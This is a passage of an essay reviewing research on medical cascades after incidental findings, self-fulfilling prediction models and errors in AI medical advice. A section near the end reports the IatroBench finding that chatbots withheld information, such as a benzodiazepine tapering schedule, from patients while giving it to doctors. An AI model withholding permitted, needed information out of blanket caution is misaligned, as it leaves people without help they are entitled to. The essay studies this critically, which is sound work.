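Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked 991 American internists about such cascades and analysed 376 replies. Almost all the respondents had seen them. Over the previous year, 31% saw cascades at least monthly that found nothing important and treatable, and 15% saw cascades at least monthly that did. Most also said that a cascade had harmed a patient, with 68% reporting psychological harm, 58% financial harm and 16% physical harm.

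The survey relies on doctors' memories, and doctors with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. But useful cascades are clearly common too. In the past year, 59% of the doctors had seen a cascade uncover a cancer, though the survey can't show how many of those cancers needed to be found.

The doctors who had pursued their most recent incidental finding also explained why, and could give more than one reason. Most (59%) thought the finding looked clinically important, 44% were following the norms of their practice or community, 31% were worried about being sued, and 20% said the patient had asked.

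Fear of lawsuits is probably not the main driver. About a fifth of the doctors had ever been sued, and only 11% of those had been sued for failing to follow up an incidental finding, or roughly 2% of the whole group. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of qualitative research, found that when doctors order tests they expect to be useless, they are usually more afraid of a bad outcome than of a lawsuit or complaint. Changing the law would not remove the fear of a bad outcome. When Ganguli and colleagues asked what would help, 42% of the doctors chose malpractice reform, while 67% wanted test reports to include evidence-based advice on what to do next.

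The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. Doctors who disliked uncertainty more were more likely to say that cascades had caused them anxiety, frustration or wasted effort, but this doesn't show that they ordered more tests.

Insurance records measure cascades more objectively. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, studied 110,183 older Americans without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. Before the operation, 12,408 of them had an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Routine tests before cataract surgery don't make it safer, and up to 43% of ECGs in healthy surgical patients look abnormal in some way.

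In the 90 days after an ECG, 16% of patients had at least one test, visit, treatment or other event that could have resulted from it. Many would have had these anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate among patients without an ECG, adjusting for differences such as age and other illnesses. This left between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients, mostly tests. The ECGs cost the public insurer Medicare about $3.3 million a year, and the events that followed cost up to $35 million.

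The study is good evidence that one cheap test can lead to a lot of spending. It is much weaker evidence of harm to patients, because insurance records don't show whether an ECG was read correctly or whether the follow-up helped. The study found about one extra heart diagnosis per 100 patients, and some of those diagnoses may have been worth making.

The study is also relevant to payment per procedure. Cascades were more common in areas with more cardiologists, and the odds were 26% higher when the ECG was performed by a heart specialist rather than a primary care doctor. Doctors who profit from follow-up care might order more of it, but specialists may also see sicker patients or notice more. Only 16% of the surveyed internists thought that changing how insurers pay would help, although such a change could affect their own income.

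Cascades don't follow every test. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) used the same method on 75,275 healthy older people who had a yearly check-up. It found about six extra events per 100 people after an ECG, five after a urine test and none after a thyroid blood test.

Hospitals sometimes do too little about what a scan finds. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 53 suspected tumours in the records of 35,081 visits to an Italian emergency department, or about 1.5 per 1,000 visits. Some may not have been incidental, since they may have caused the symptoms that brought the patient in. The paper estimates that 15–20% of the 53 might be overdiagnosed. Yet the hospital sent 72% of the patients home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan.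 A less sensitive scanner would have spared perhaps ten people a useless diagnosis, but the others needed a doctor to follow up what the scan had shown.

### Monitoring prostate cancer

The best test of a gentler response is ProtecT, a British trial that offered men aged 50 to 69 a PSA blood test. Researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which meant regular PSA tests and treatment if the cancer seemed to be progressing. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*.

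| After about 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer had spread to distant parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The differences in deaths were small enough to be due to chance. Monitoring also spared many men the side effects of surgery. Six years after joining the trial, 17% of the men in the surgery group used pads for leaking urine, compared with 8% in the monitoring group.

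However, the cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men as in the other groups, which can mean pain and years of hormone treatment even for men it doesn't kill. A man could reasonably choose surgery to avoid that risk. Still, ProtecT shows that doctors can tell a man he has cancer, hold off on treatment, and leave him about as likely to survive it as if they had treated him immediately. Because ProtecT was a randomized trial with long follow-up, it is stronger evidence than anything available for incidental findings. Davenport wants similar trials for incidental findings, with some patients assigned to have no aggressive follow-up.

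### Size thresholds for nodules

Another reform is to agree in advance which findings doctors can ignore. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, publishes the best-known rules for small lumps in the lung, called nodules. In 2005 it advised no follow-up for nodules of up to 4 mm in people at low risk of cancer. In 2017 it raised the limit for solid nodules to just under 6 mm, because fewer than 1% of nodules below that size are cancerous. For people at high risk, such as heavy smokers, it made a repeat scan after a year optional for nodules this small.

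The same kind of lung nodule can call for different responses in different people. In *When to Respond to Incidental Findings*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Davenport says that a small lung nodule is often benign but deserves more attention in a smoker. Radiologists often can't make this distinction because they see only a short note about why the patient came in. He suggests using software to show them the patient's risk factors.

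Higher thresholds avoid a lot of follow-up but delay some diagnoses. *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky et al., 2015) applied newer rules to scans from a large American trial. The rules raised the threshold for most nodules from 4 mm to 6 mm. On the first scan, the share of people without cancer who would have needed extra follow-up fell from 26.6% to 12.8%, but sensitivity also fell, from 93.5% to 84.9%. People in a screening programme have another scan a year later, which may catch a cancer that has grown, but someone with an incidental nodule may never have another.

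For thyroid nodules, the best rules combine size with appearance on ultrasound. *Reducing the Number of Unnecessary Thyroid Biopsies While Improving Diagnostic Accuracy* (Grani et al., 2019) examined 502 nodules that doctors had already chosen to biopsy. Following the American College of Radiology's rules would have avoided 268 of those biopsies, and about 2% of the nodules left alone would have been cancer. That looks like a good trade, because most thyroid cancers grow slowly.

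Welch and Black also favour thresholds like these. As long as doctors follow them, the scanner can be as sensitive as its makers want.

### Can doctors leave a finding alone?

Doctors don't always follow the rule, and reassurance alone seems to have little effect on them. Diagnostic Imaging's *Managing Incidentalomas in Radiology* describes a study of phrases such as "most likely a cyst", which radiologists used when they thought the chance of cancer was below 1%. Doctors who received these reports still ordered follow-up in up to 46% of cases.

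In a randomized trial of about 250,000 patients in four American health systems, Jarvik and colleagues (2020) tested whether better wording would help. They added a note to spine scan reports explaining how common the findings are in people without back pain. The note did not reduce the overall amount of spine care patients received over the next year, although doctors prescribed slightly fewer opioids.

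A firm rule may work better than a reassuring note because it lets the doctor rely on someone else's authority when doing nothing. In Ganguli and colleagues' survey, 53% of doctors knew of no guideline for their most recent incidental finding. But guidelines can make things worse, as the American adrenal rules did for the man with the lump. Davenport says that most of the recommended follow-up lacks evidence that it improves patients' health or is worth its cost. In one model of larger pancreatic cysts of the common type, repeated scans would generally add less than six months to the lives of people over 60, and only about a month for those who were very old and had other illnesses.

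Stopping a test is sometimes easier than changing how people respond to its results. 2 Minute Medicine's *Intervention to reduce low value preoperative care for patients undergoing cataract surgery* describes a programme that cut the share of patients given ECGs, chest X-rays and blood tests from roughly 85–95% to 20–40%. The study wasn't randomized, but the drop in testing lasted at least a year. These tests don't help cataract patients, so stopping them loses nothing. The man with the suspected kidney stone did need his scan, so skipping it wouldn't have helped him.

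Some radiologists have suggested leaving harmless findings out of their reports. That would spare patients both worry and follow-up, but a patient who never hears about a lump is in the same position as one whose scanner missed it. Software could also make it harder to leave findings out, because if it marks every lump in a saved file, the file is evidence that the radiologist ignored any lump missing from the report.

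Monitoring has a similar weakness, because many patients eventually have the treatment they put off. By the end of ProtecT, 61% of the men in the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy. *Long-Term Outcomes in Patients Using Protocol-Directed Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* (Newcomb et al., 2024), a North American study of 2,155 men, found that 49% had treatment within ten years. Some of these men needed it because their cancers had grown or looked more dangerous on a later biopsy, which is what monitoring is meant to detect. Others may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

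Results for small thyroid cancers are more encouraging. *Patient Age Is Significantly Related to the Progression of Papillary Microcarcinoma of the Thyroid Under Observation* (Ito et al., 2014) reports on 1,235 patients at Kuma Hospital in Japan who chose regular scans instead of immediate surgery for cancers of up to 1 cm. Over an average of about five years, 191 of them (15%) had surgery. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the prostate studies, because more of these patients will probably have surgery later and because they chose monitoring at a hospital that specialised in it.

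These rates can determine whether monitoring is worthwhile for marginal findings. In the earlier calculation, treating a marginal finding had an expected benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 1. Suppose monitoring keeps all of that benefit and does no harm itself, and that late treatment does as much harm as early treatment. Monitoring is then worthwhile only if fewer than half of the patients are eventually treated. At the Japanese rate, the net benefit per finding would be 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.35. At the ProtecT rate, it would be 0.5 − 0.61 = −0.11, so patients would have been better off, on average, without the finding. Counting the harm from years of scans and worry would lower both figures.

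## The case for judging decisions rather than predictions

What people do about a forecast can affect whether it comes true, whereas removing a thyroid tumour doesn't change whether it was cancer. If software predicts that a patient will die within six months and her doctors stop treating her, she may die because they stopped, and the forecast will look correct.

Some researchers conclude that evaluators should judge a predictor by the decisions it changes, not by its accuracy. They see introducing a predictor as an intervention, much like introducing a drug, that helps or harms people through those decisions. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues that evaluators should start by measuring a system's full effects in the setting where people use it.

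The same test works for detectors. In the earlier calculation, the better detector's extra findings were all true, but acting on them lowered the total benefit by 25. Someone judging by decisions would record that loss without first settling whether the detector or the doctors were to blame.

### How a model can harm patients and look more accurate

The clearest example is a hypothetical cancer centre in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025). The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but the treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre uses its own records to build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will be alive in six months. It then gives radiotherapy only to patients with good prospects, assuming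 that the side effects are worth it for them.

Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the centre treats only patients who don't benefit from it.

A made-up example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose there are 200 patients, half with fast-growing tumours and half with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the fast group and 60% of the slow group survive six months. Without it, 20% of the fast group and 60% of the slow group do.

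The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC (area under the curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. This model gives only two different forecasts, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of survivors who got the better forecast) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who got the worse one).

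| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast group, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow group, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| All patients, alive at six months | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Specificity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| AUC | (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60 | (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71 |

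Twenty more patients die within six months, which makes the model appear to perform better. It had already ranked them as likely to die, so their deaths widen the gap between the two groups.

The original forecast was correct, since 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived when they had radiotherapy. The centre wrongly treated a forecast of survival *with* radiotherapy as a guide to who needed it. The police made the same kind of mistake when they took "describes violence" to mean "likely attacker".

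The centre could have used the same model well by treating the patients with the worst prospects. Survival would have stayed at 50%, and the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours would have avoided the side effects. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so anyone comparing the two policies by AUC would have preferred the harmful one.

### When rising accuracy means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. One yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, divides patients into two groups. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. The model *f* then gives each group *x* a predicted probability of some outcome, and doctors follow a threshold policy with a cut-off λ:

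treat group *x* if *f*(*x*) > λ, and otherwise do not treat it

If the outcome is something good, like survival, doctors reserve treatment for patients likely to do well. If it is something bad, like a heart attack, they treat patients at high risk. The mix of patients stays the same, and the new policy treats one group but not the other.

A model is *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. For a good outcome, that means

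*p*(outcome | *x*, new policy) < *p*(outcome | *x*, old policy)

and for a bad outcome the inequality is reversed. Only one group's treatment changes, so a model that harms that group also makes patients worse off on average. A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before:

AUC(new policy) ≥ AUC(old policy)

The new policy harms a group when it takes away a treatment that was helping the group or starts one that hurts it. Whether the model is self-fulfilling depends on how treatment affects the predicted outcome. Provided neither group's outcome is certain, the model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and never if treatment makes it less likely in both. If treatment makes the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, the model may or may not be self-fulfilling.

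The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. It is self-fulfilling because radiotherapy never makes survival less likely, and it is harmful because the fast group loses a treatment that was helping. Neither condition includes the model's accuracy on past patients, so excellent results in validation studies would not have prevented the harm.

In this setting, an evaluator who knows the old policy and the change in AUC can work out whether the model did harm.

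| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart, either because patients with good prospects do better or because those with poor prospects do worse. The old policy shows which group's treatment changed.

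The bottom row covers a very common use of prediction, starting a preventive drug in people at high risk. If the drug works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's, and the model gets worse at telling the groups apart. If the radiotherapy example were reversed, so that a centre went from treating no one to treating fast-growing tumours, survival would rise from 40% to 50% while the model's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Similarly, a school that successfully helps the pupils it expects to drop out would make its own forecasts less accurate.

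Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. Some models caused harm while their AUC rose, even when the treatment effects were moderate, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The radiotherapy case is therefore probably not a rare exception, but simulations can't show how often real hospitals make this mistake.

### Calibration and retraining

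A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The radiotherapy model is not calibrated after deployment, because it predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. Measuring calibration therefore reveals a problem that can't be seen from AUC.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove something more surprising. If a model was calibrated on past patients, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, one of two things is true:

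- the group's treatment did not change, or
- treatment makes no difference to the group's chance of the outcome.

If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its predictions match each group's survival rate at both times. The predictions are the same, so deploying the model has not changed any group's survival rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

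That conclusion goes a little too far, because the proof concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, its model would have stayed calibrated and 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a useless treatment, which anyone worried about overtreatment would consider a success. The proof also relies on there being only two groups. In a model with many features, some patients with the same predicted risk could do better and others worse, and the changes could cancel out.

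When a model does lose calibration, outcomes worse than predicted may mean the new policy is harming patients, and better outcomes may mean it is helping them. But a change in the mix of patients or in some other part of their care can produce the same error.

Hospitals often respond to errors like these by retraining the model on recent data, but here that would hide the harm. The retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival for the fast group, its AUC would be 0.71, and doctors would have even more reason to think treating these patients was pointless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This might reduce the problem, but it leaves less data to learn from. In this case, every recent patient in the fast group had gone without treatment because of the model.

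### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of this problem. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source, and developers look for the model with the smallest average error on those data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when decision-makers use it. The model's *performative risk* is

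PR(θ) = E<sub>*Z* ~ *D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; θ)]

Here *Z* is one person's features and outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a bad prediction, and E is the average. The formula gives the average penalty on data the model helped create. Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes, which makes the best model hard to find.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would make better predictions on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce.

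A simplified version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose a coin would naturally land heads 70% of the time, but each percentage point above 50% in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining moves the forecast to 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and further rounds bring both to 75%, where the forecast is stable.

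The optimal forecast is 83.3%, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The overly high forecast makes the coin more biased towards heads, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough in response to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. They also give conditions under which every stable model is close to an optimal one.

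Neither property guarantees that anyone is better off. With a cut-off of 50%, the retrained radiotherapy model is stable, because it correctly predicts 20% and 60% survival and doctors keep treating only the slow group. It is also optimal. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original model when everyone was treated, because the fast group's deaths are now easier to predict. A developer who minimised prediction error would therefore choose the policy with 20 more deaths.

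The penalty in the formula could count deaths instead of errors, but most of the field has concentrated on prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. Kim and Perdomo (2022) come closer to judging decisions in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. They show how to build a single predictor from which people with different goals can each work out their best decision, when a decision affects the outcome of the person it concerns.

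### Forecasts that depend on past care

Real medical models often have the weakness that the cancer centre overlooked. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out that a model which ignores treatment predicts what will happen "under current care". Such a prediction can be accurate but still a poor guide to changing that care.

One model predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because in the past they had often received intensive hospital care and done well. Sending them home would have removed the care that made the prediction accurate.

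British family doctors use QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers did not account for statins that people started during the study. Some people may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people in the study later took statins.

Adding treatment to the model doesn't necessarily help. A model from New Zealand, based on more than 400,000 people, includes whether a person takes medication for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes, it estimates a five-year risk of 11% if she takes the medication and 8% if she doesn't. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people who have had high blood pressure in the past, and the model leaves out that history. A doctor who took the difference to be the medication's effect would take her off a useful drug.

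Models that guide doctors to withhold treatment are the most worrying, because they match the top row of the table. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of small cell lung cancer scores, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Patients benefit if the treatment is as futile as the scores imply, but if it isn't, withholding it makes them die sooner and the scores look more accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule of this kind for a machine that oxygenates the blood of people whose lungs are failing. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival and doctors stop offering them the machine, nobody will notice when the technology has improved enough to save them.

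None of these examples documents a model that harmed patients in this way after doctors started using it, but such harm would be hard to document. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prophecy can fulfil itself even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect to die, and she would have died anyway, the forecast did no harm. The records would look the same if she could have survived on life support, so doctors can't tell from them whether the forecast was right.

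### Why a rational user can still do worse

More careful reasoning by doctors would help but wouldn't be enough. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary doctor whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had very little treatment, aggressive treatment might extend her life, but if those patients had the most aggressive treatment, she would probably be better off with palliative care. The doctor needs to know how past patients were treated, which the forecast alone doesn't reveal.

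Nyberg and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational doctor choosing between two doses of a drug with the help of a model trained on 1,000 past patients. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the drug worked, the model's forecast corrected the mistake and patients did better. When the doctor was wrong only about how past patients had been treated, the forecast could lead the doctor to a false conclusion about the drug, and some patients did worse than they would have without the model.

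This result is consistent with Good's proof that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose from free evidence. The proof concerns what the decision-maker expects given their own beliefs, and here one of those beliefs is wrong. Calibration doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated forecast describes outcomes under past treatment, not under a different treatment. Real doctors don't reason like the simulated one, so the study can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that telling doctors how the patients in a model's training data were treated could prevent some harm.

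### Trials and causal models

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a setting much simpler than a real hospital. Most models use many features, most doctors were already treating some patients and not others, and few doctors follow a cut-off mechanically. The paper leaves these cases to future work, so an evaluator can't safely apply its table to most real models. But one counterexample, even in a simple setting, is enough to show that a rising AUC doesn't prove a model is helping.

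A more practical objection is that medicine already has the solution in randomized trials. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, calls them the gold standard for measuring how a change in treatment affects patients. He also says that British hospitals don't yet use outcome-prediction models widely, and that the problem is less serious for software that helps with diagnosis.

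Simpson is right that diagnosis is different, but he describes overdiagnosis as false positives, which regulators already check for. Overdiagnosed patients are true positives, so those checks would miss them. Judging software by patients' outcomes would count the harm to them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues agree with Simpson about trials, and recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others. They object that hospitals sometimes adopt models based on accuracy alone, and that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring AI focus mostly on predictive performance. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a simpler check, a yes-or-no test of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. A "yes" would mean that evaluators shouldn't trust accuracy after deployment, but they still wouldn't know whether patients were better off.

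Trials are also slow and expensive, and developers often update models. Nercessian (2025) proposes reusing data from an earlier trial for patients about whom the old and new models agree. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses old trial data to estimate the best and worst effects a new model could have. In a simulation based on bail decisions, this method reduced the gap between the two estimates from 0.70 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

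Zhang and colleagues assume that "correct predictions cause no harm", or more exactly that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Overdiagnosis breaks that assumption, because a patient with a harmless cancer is better off if the software misses it. They provide a way to check the assumption. If a trial included two models, researchers can look at the patients for whom only one model was right and see whether those patients did better with the model that was wrong. If so, the assumption is false. But the check compares averages, so a large benefit to patients with dangerous tumours could hide the harm to those with harmless ones.

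The other proposed solution is to build models that predict what would happen under each treatment, which van Geloven and colleagues call "predictions under interventions". Such a model would have shown the cancer centre that radiotherapy raised survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and left it at 60% for the others, making the right policy obvious. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) extends the idea to patients with many possible treatments and repeated risk assessments, though it warns that users need to validate the assumptions carefully.

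But the cancer centre could not have built this model from its own records, because it had treated everyone and had no untreated patients to learn from. It would have needed a trial, or records from hospitals that treated only some of their patients. If the developers used the hospital records, they would have to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others. Otherwise, another model could make a useful drug appear to raise the risk.

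## The case that errors and omissions do more damage

Sceptics argue that AI systems do most of their damage by being wrong or by leaving something out, so the three views so far are mistaken to start from correct outputs. They add that worrying about correct outputs makes bad products look better than they are and gives developers an excuse to withhold useful information.

The earlier calculation partly supports this view. Acting on a marginal finding did a net harm of 0.5, while acting on a finding that both detectors made did a net good of 3, so missing one of those does as much harm as acting on six marginal ones. A hospital that switched off the better detector to prevent overtreatment, without a replacement, would avoid a net harm of 25 but lose a net good of 150.

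### Products that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues made the sceptical argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT came out. They complained that academics and policymakers debated the ethics of AI systems without first asking whether the systems worked. Michigan's fraud detection software, MIDAS, produced more than 20,000 false accusations of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

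Critics of AI can make things worse by taking companies' claims at face value. Raji and colleagues call this "criti-hype", a word they borrow from the writer Vinsel. For example, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had a product that was barely better than chance at scoring voters' personalities, yet many people feared the firm could sway elections by profiling them.

The same could happen with worries about correct outputs. Someone who asks how the police should respond to an accurate crime forecast has already assumed the forecast is accurate. Raji and colleagues think it can't be, because nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Many victims never report the crimes, and the police find more crime in the places they patrol.

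It makes sense to check whether a product works before deciding what to do with its output. But the paper can't show that failures do more harm than correct outputs, because its sample contains only failures. Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 where the product supposedly used AI or data and the technology had failed.

In some of these cases, people also responded badly to the output. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for foreign students in the UK who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which runs the British immigration system, started cancelling visas without asking an expert whether the evidence was reliable. Estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. A more accurate classifier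 would have protected some innocent students, and so would checking the evidence before cancelling visas.

Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a product failure, while people who want to reform how institutions respond to AI outputs would blame the institution. Here they disagree more about what to call the failure than about what went wrong.

The list of failure types is still relevant, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced it in a discussion of general-purpose AI. The picture of a market full of broken products is less accurate now, since today's chatbots give a lot of good medical advice. The sceptics' best evidence about these systems concerns what their advice leaves out.

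### Incomplete medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 100 test cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case also has ten variants that change details without changing the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9, according to whether its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. A system makes an error of commission if it recommends an action that the doctors thought inappropriate, and an error of omission if it leaves out one they thought appropriate. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

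The main analysis in the 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

This is good evidence that AI advice is more likely to leave out something important than to recommend something dangerous. The exact share of severe errors that were omissions is less certain, because the software that graded the answers often recorded an omission when a model had implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added anyway. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors among the weaker models, so the share may fall as models improve.

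The benchmark is much less informative about harm from correct outputs. The doctors could mark a needless scan as inappropriate, but nobody followed real patients to see what a scan led to, and the ratings excluded financial costs. The standard also comes from specialists who mostly work in academic hospitals. If they order too many tests, a model that sensibly leaves one out will lose points for an omission.

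*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models to grade 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm. Informational harm, which includes false and incomplete information, accounted for most of the answers the models flagged as critical. But the models received only the question and the answer, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to a patient.

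Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, with different access to AI. Doctors did somewhat better when they could use AI, but they often left out the chatbot's good recommendations and would have scored higher if they had included everything it suggested. The output was correct and people did too little with it, much like the Italian emergency department that sent patients home without a plan for their suspected tumours. This supports both the sceptics' view that omissions matter and the reformers' view that the fault lies in how people respond to the output.

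### Withholding correct information

Developers train chatbots to be cautious about medical advice. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether this makes them withhold information that patients need. It tests six models on 60 clinical scenarios written by its author, a physician. Some scenarios come in pairs, one written as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's. In one pair, a model gave the doctor a schedule for gradually stopping benzodiazepines, sedatives that can be dangerous to stop suddenly, but did not give one to the patient who asked for it.

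The clearest result comes from a checklist of things a good answer should include. Its items fall into two groups, those that safety training might discourage a model from mentioning and those it would not. The figures exclude one of the six models, GPT-5.2, which often returned blank answers to doctors.

| Checklist items | Included for doctors | Included for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training might discourage them | 82.0% | 68.9% |
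| Safety training would not discourage them | 72.9% | 71.2% |

If the models had simply given patients shorter answers, both rows should have shown a similar drop. But the table is based on only eight pairs of scenarios, and when the analysis treats each pair as one observation, the difference between the rows falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

The overall scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, rated the harm from omissions 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors, on a scale where a blank answer scores 4. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the gap was 0.22, and most of it came from Llama 4, which also did badly with doctors. The gap for Claude's answers was 0.65 when Claude scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Two other judges found gaps small enough to be due to chance.

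Besides who is asking, the two versions of a scenario differ in their wording and requests, and the doctor's version implies that a doctor will supervise the treatment. A model might reasonably give a drug schedule to a doctor but hesitate to give it to someone with no supervision. *IatroBench* doesn't test whether patients would follow the schedule safely, because it compares answers with clinical guidelines rather than patient outcomes. It also uses scenarios designed to set caution against helpfulness, so it can't show how often the two conflict in ordinary use.

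Even so, the benzodiazepine case shows that caution can also cause harm. A patient who can't get a tapering schedule may stop the drug suddenly, which could be worse than following one without supervision. Outside medicine, harm may have resulted when OpenAI did not alert police to the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

This is a strong argument against blanket caution but a weaker one against the restraint Welch and Black defend, which concerns small abnormalities in people who feel well. The patient in the benzodiazepine case already has a problem and is asking how to deal with it. A developer could set a high threshold for reporting tiny thyroid nodules and still have its AI answer her question, without any inconsistency.

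*Defensive AI* (2026), by the same author, argues that withholding information may also be a legal risk. Companies make chatbots hedge to avoid being sued for bad advice, but they may become liable if a chatbot recognises a life-threatening condition and doesn't mention it. If courts accepted this, developers would have a reason to make their systems mention everything. Radiologists already report everything they see, partly for fear of being sued, and this starts cascades of follow-up tests.

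### What incident databases count

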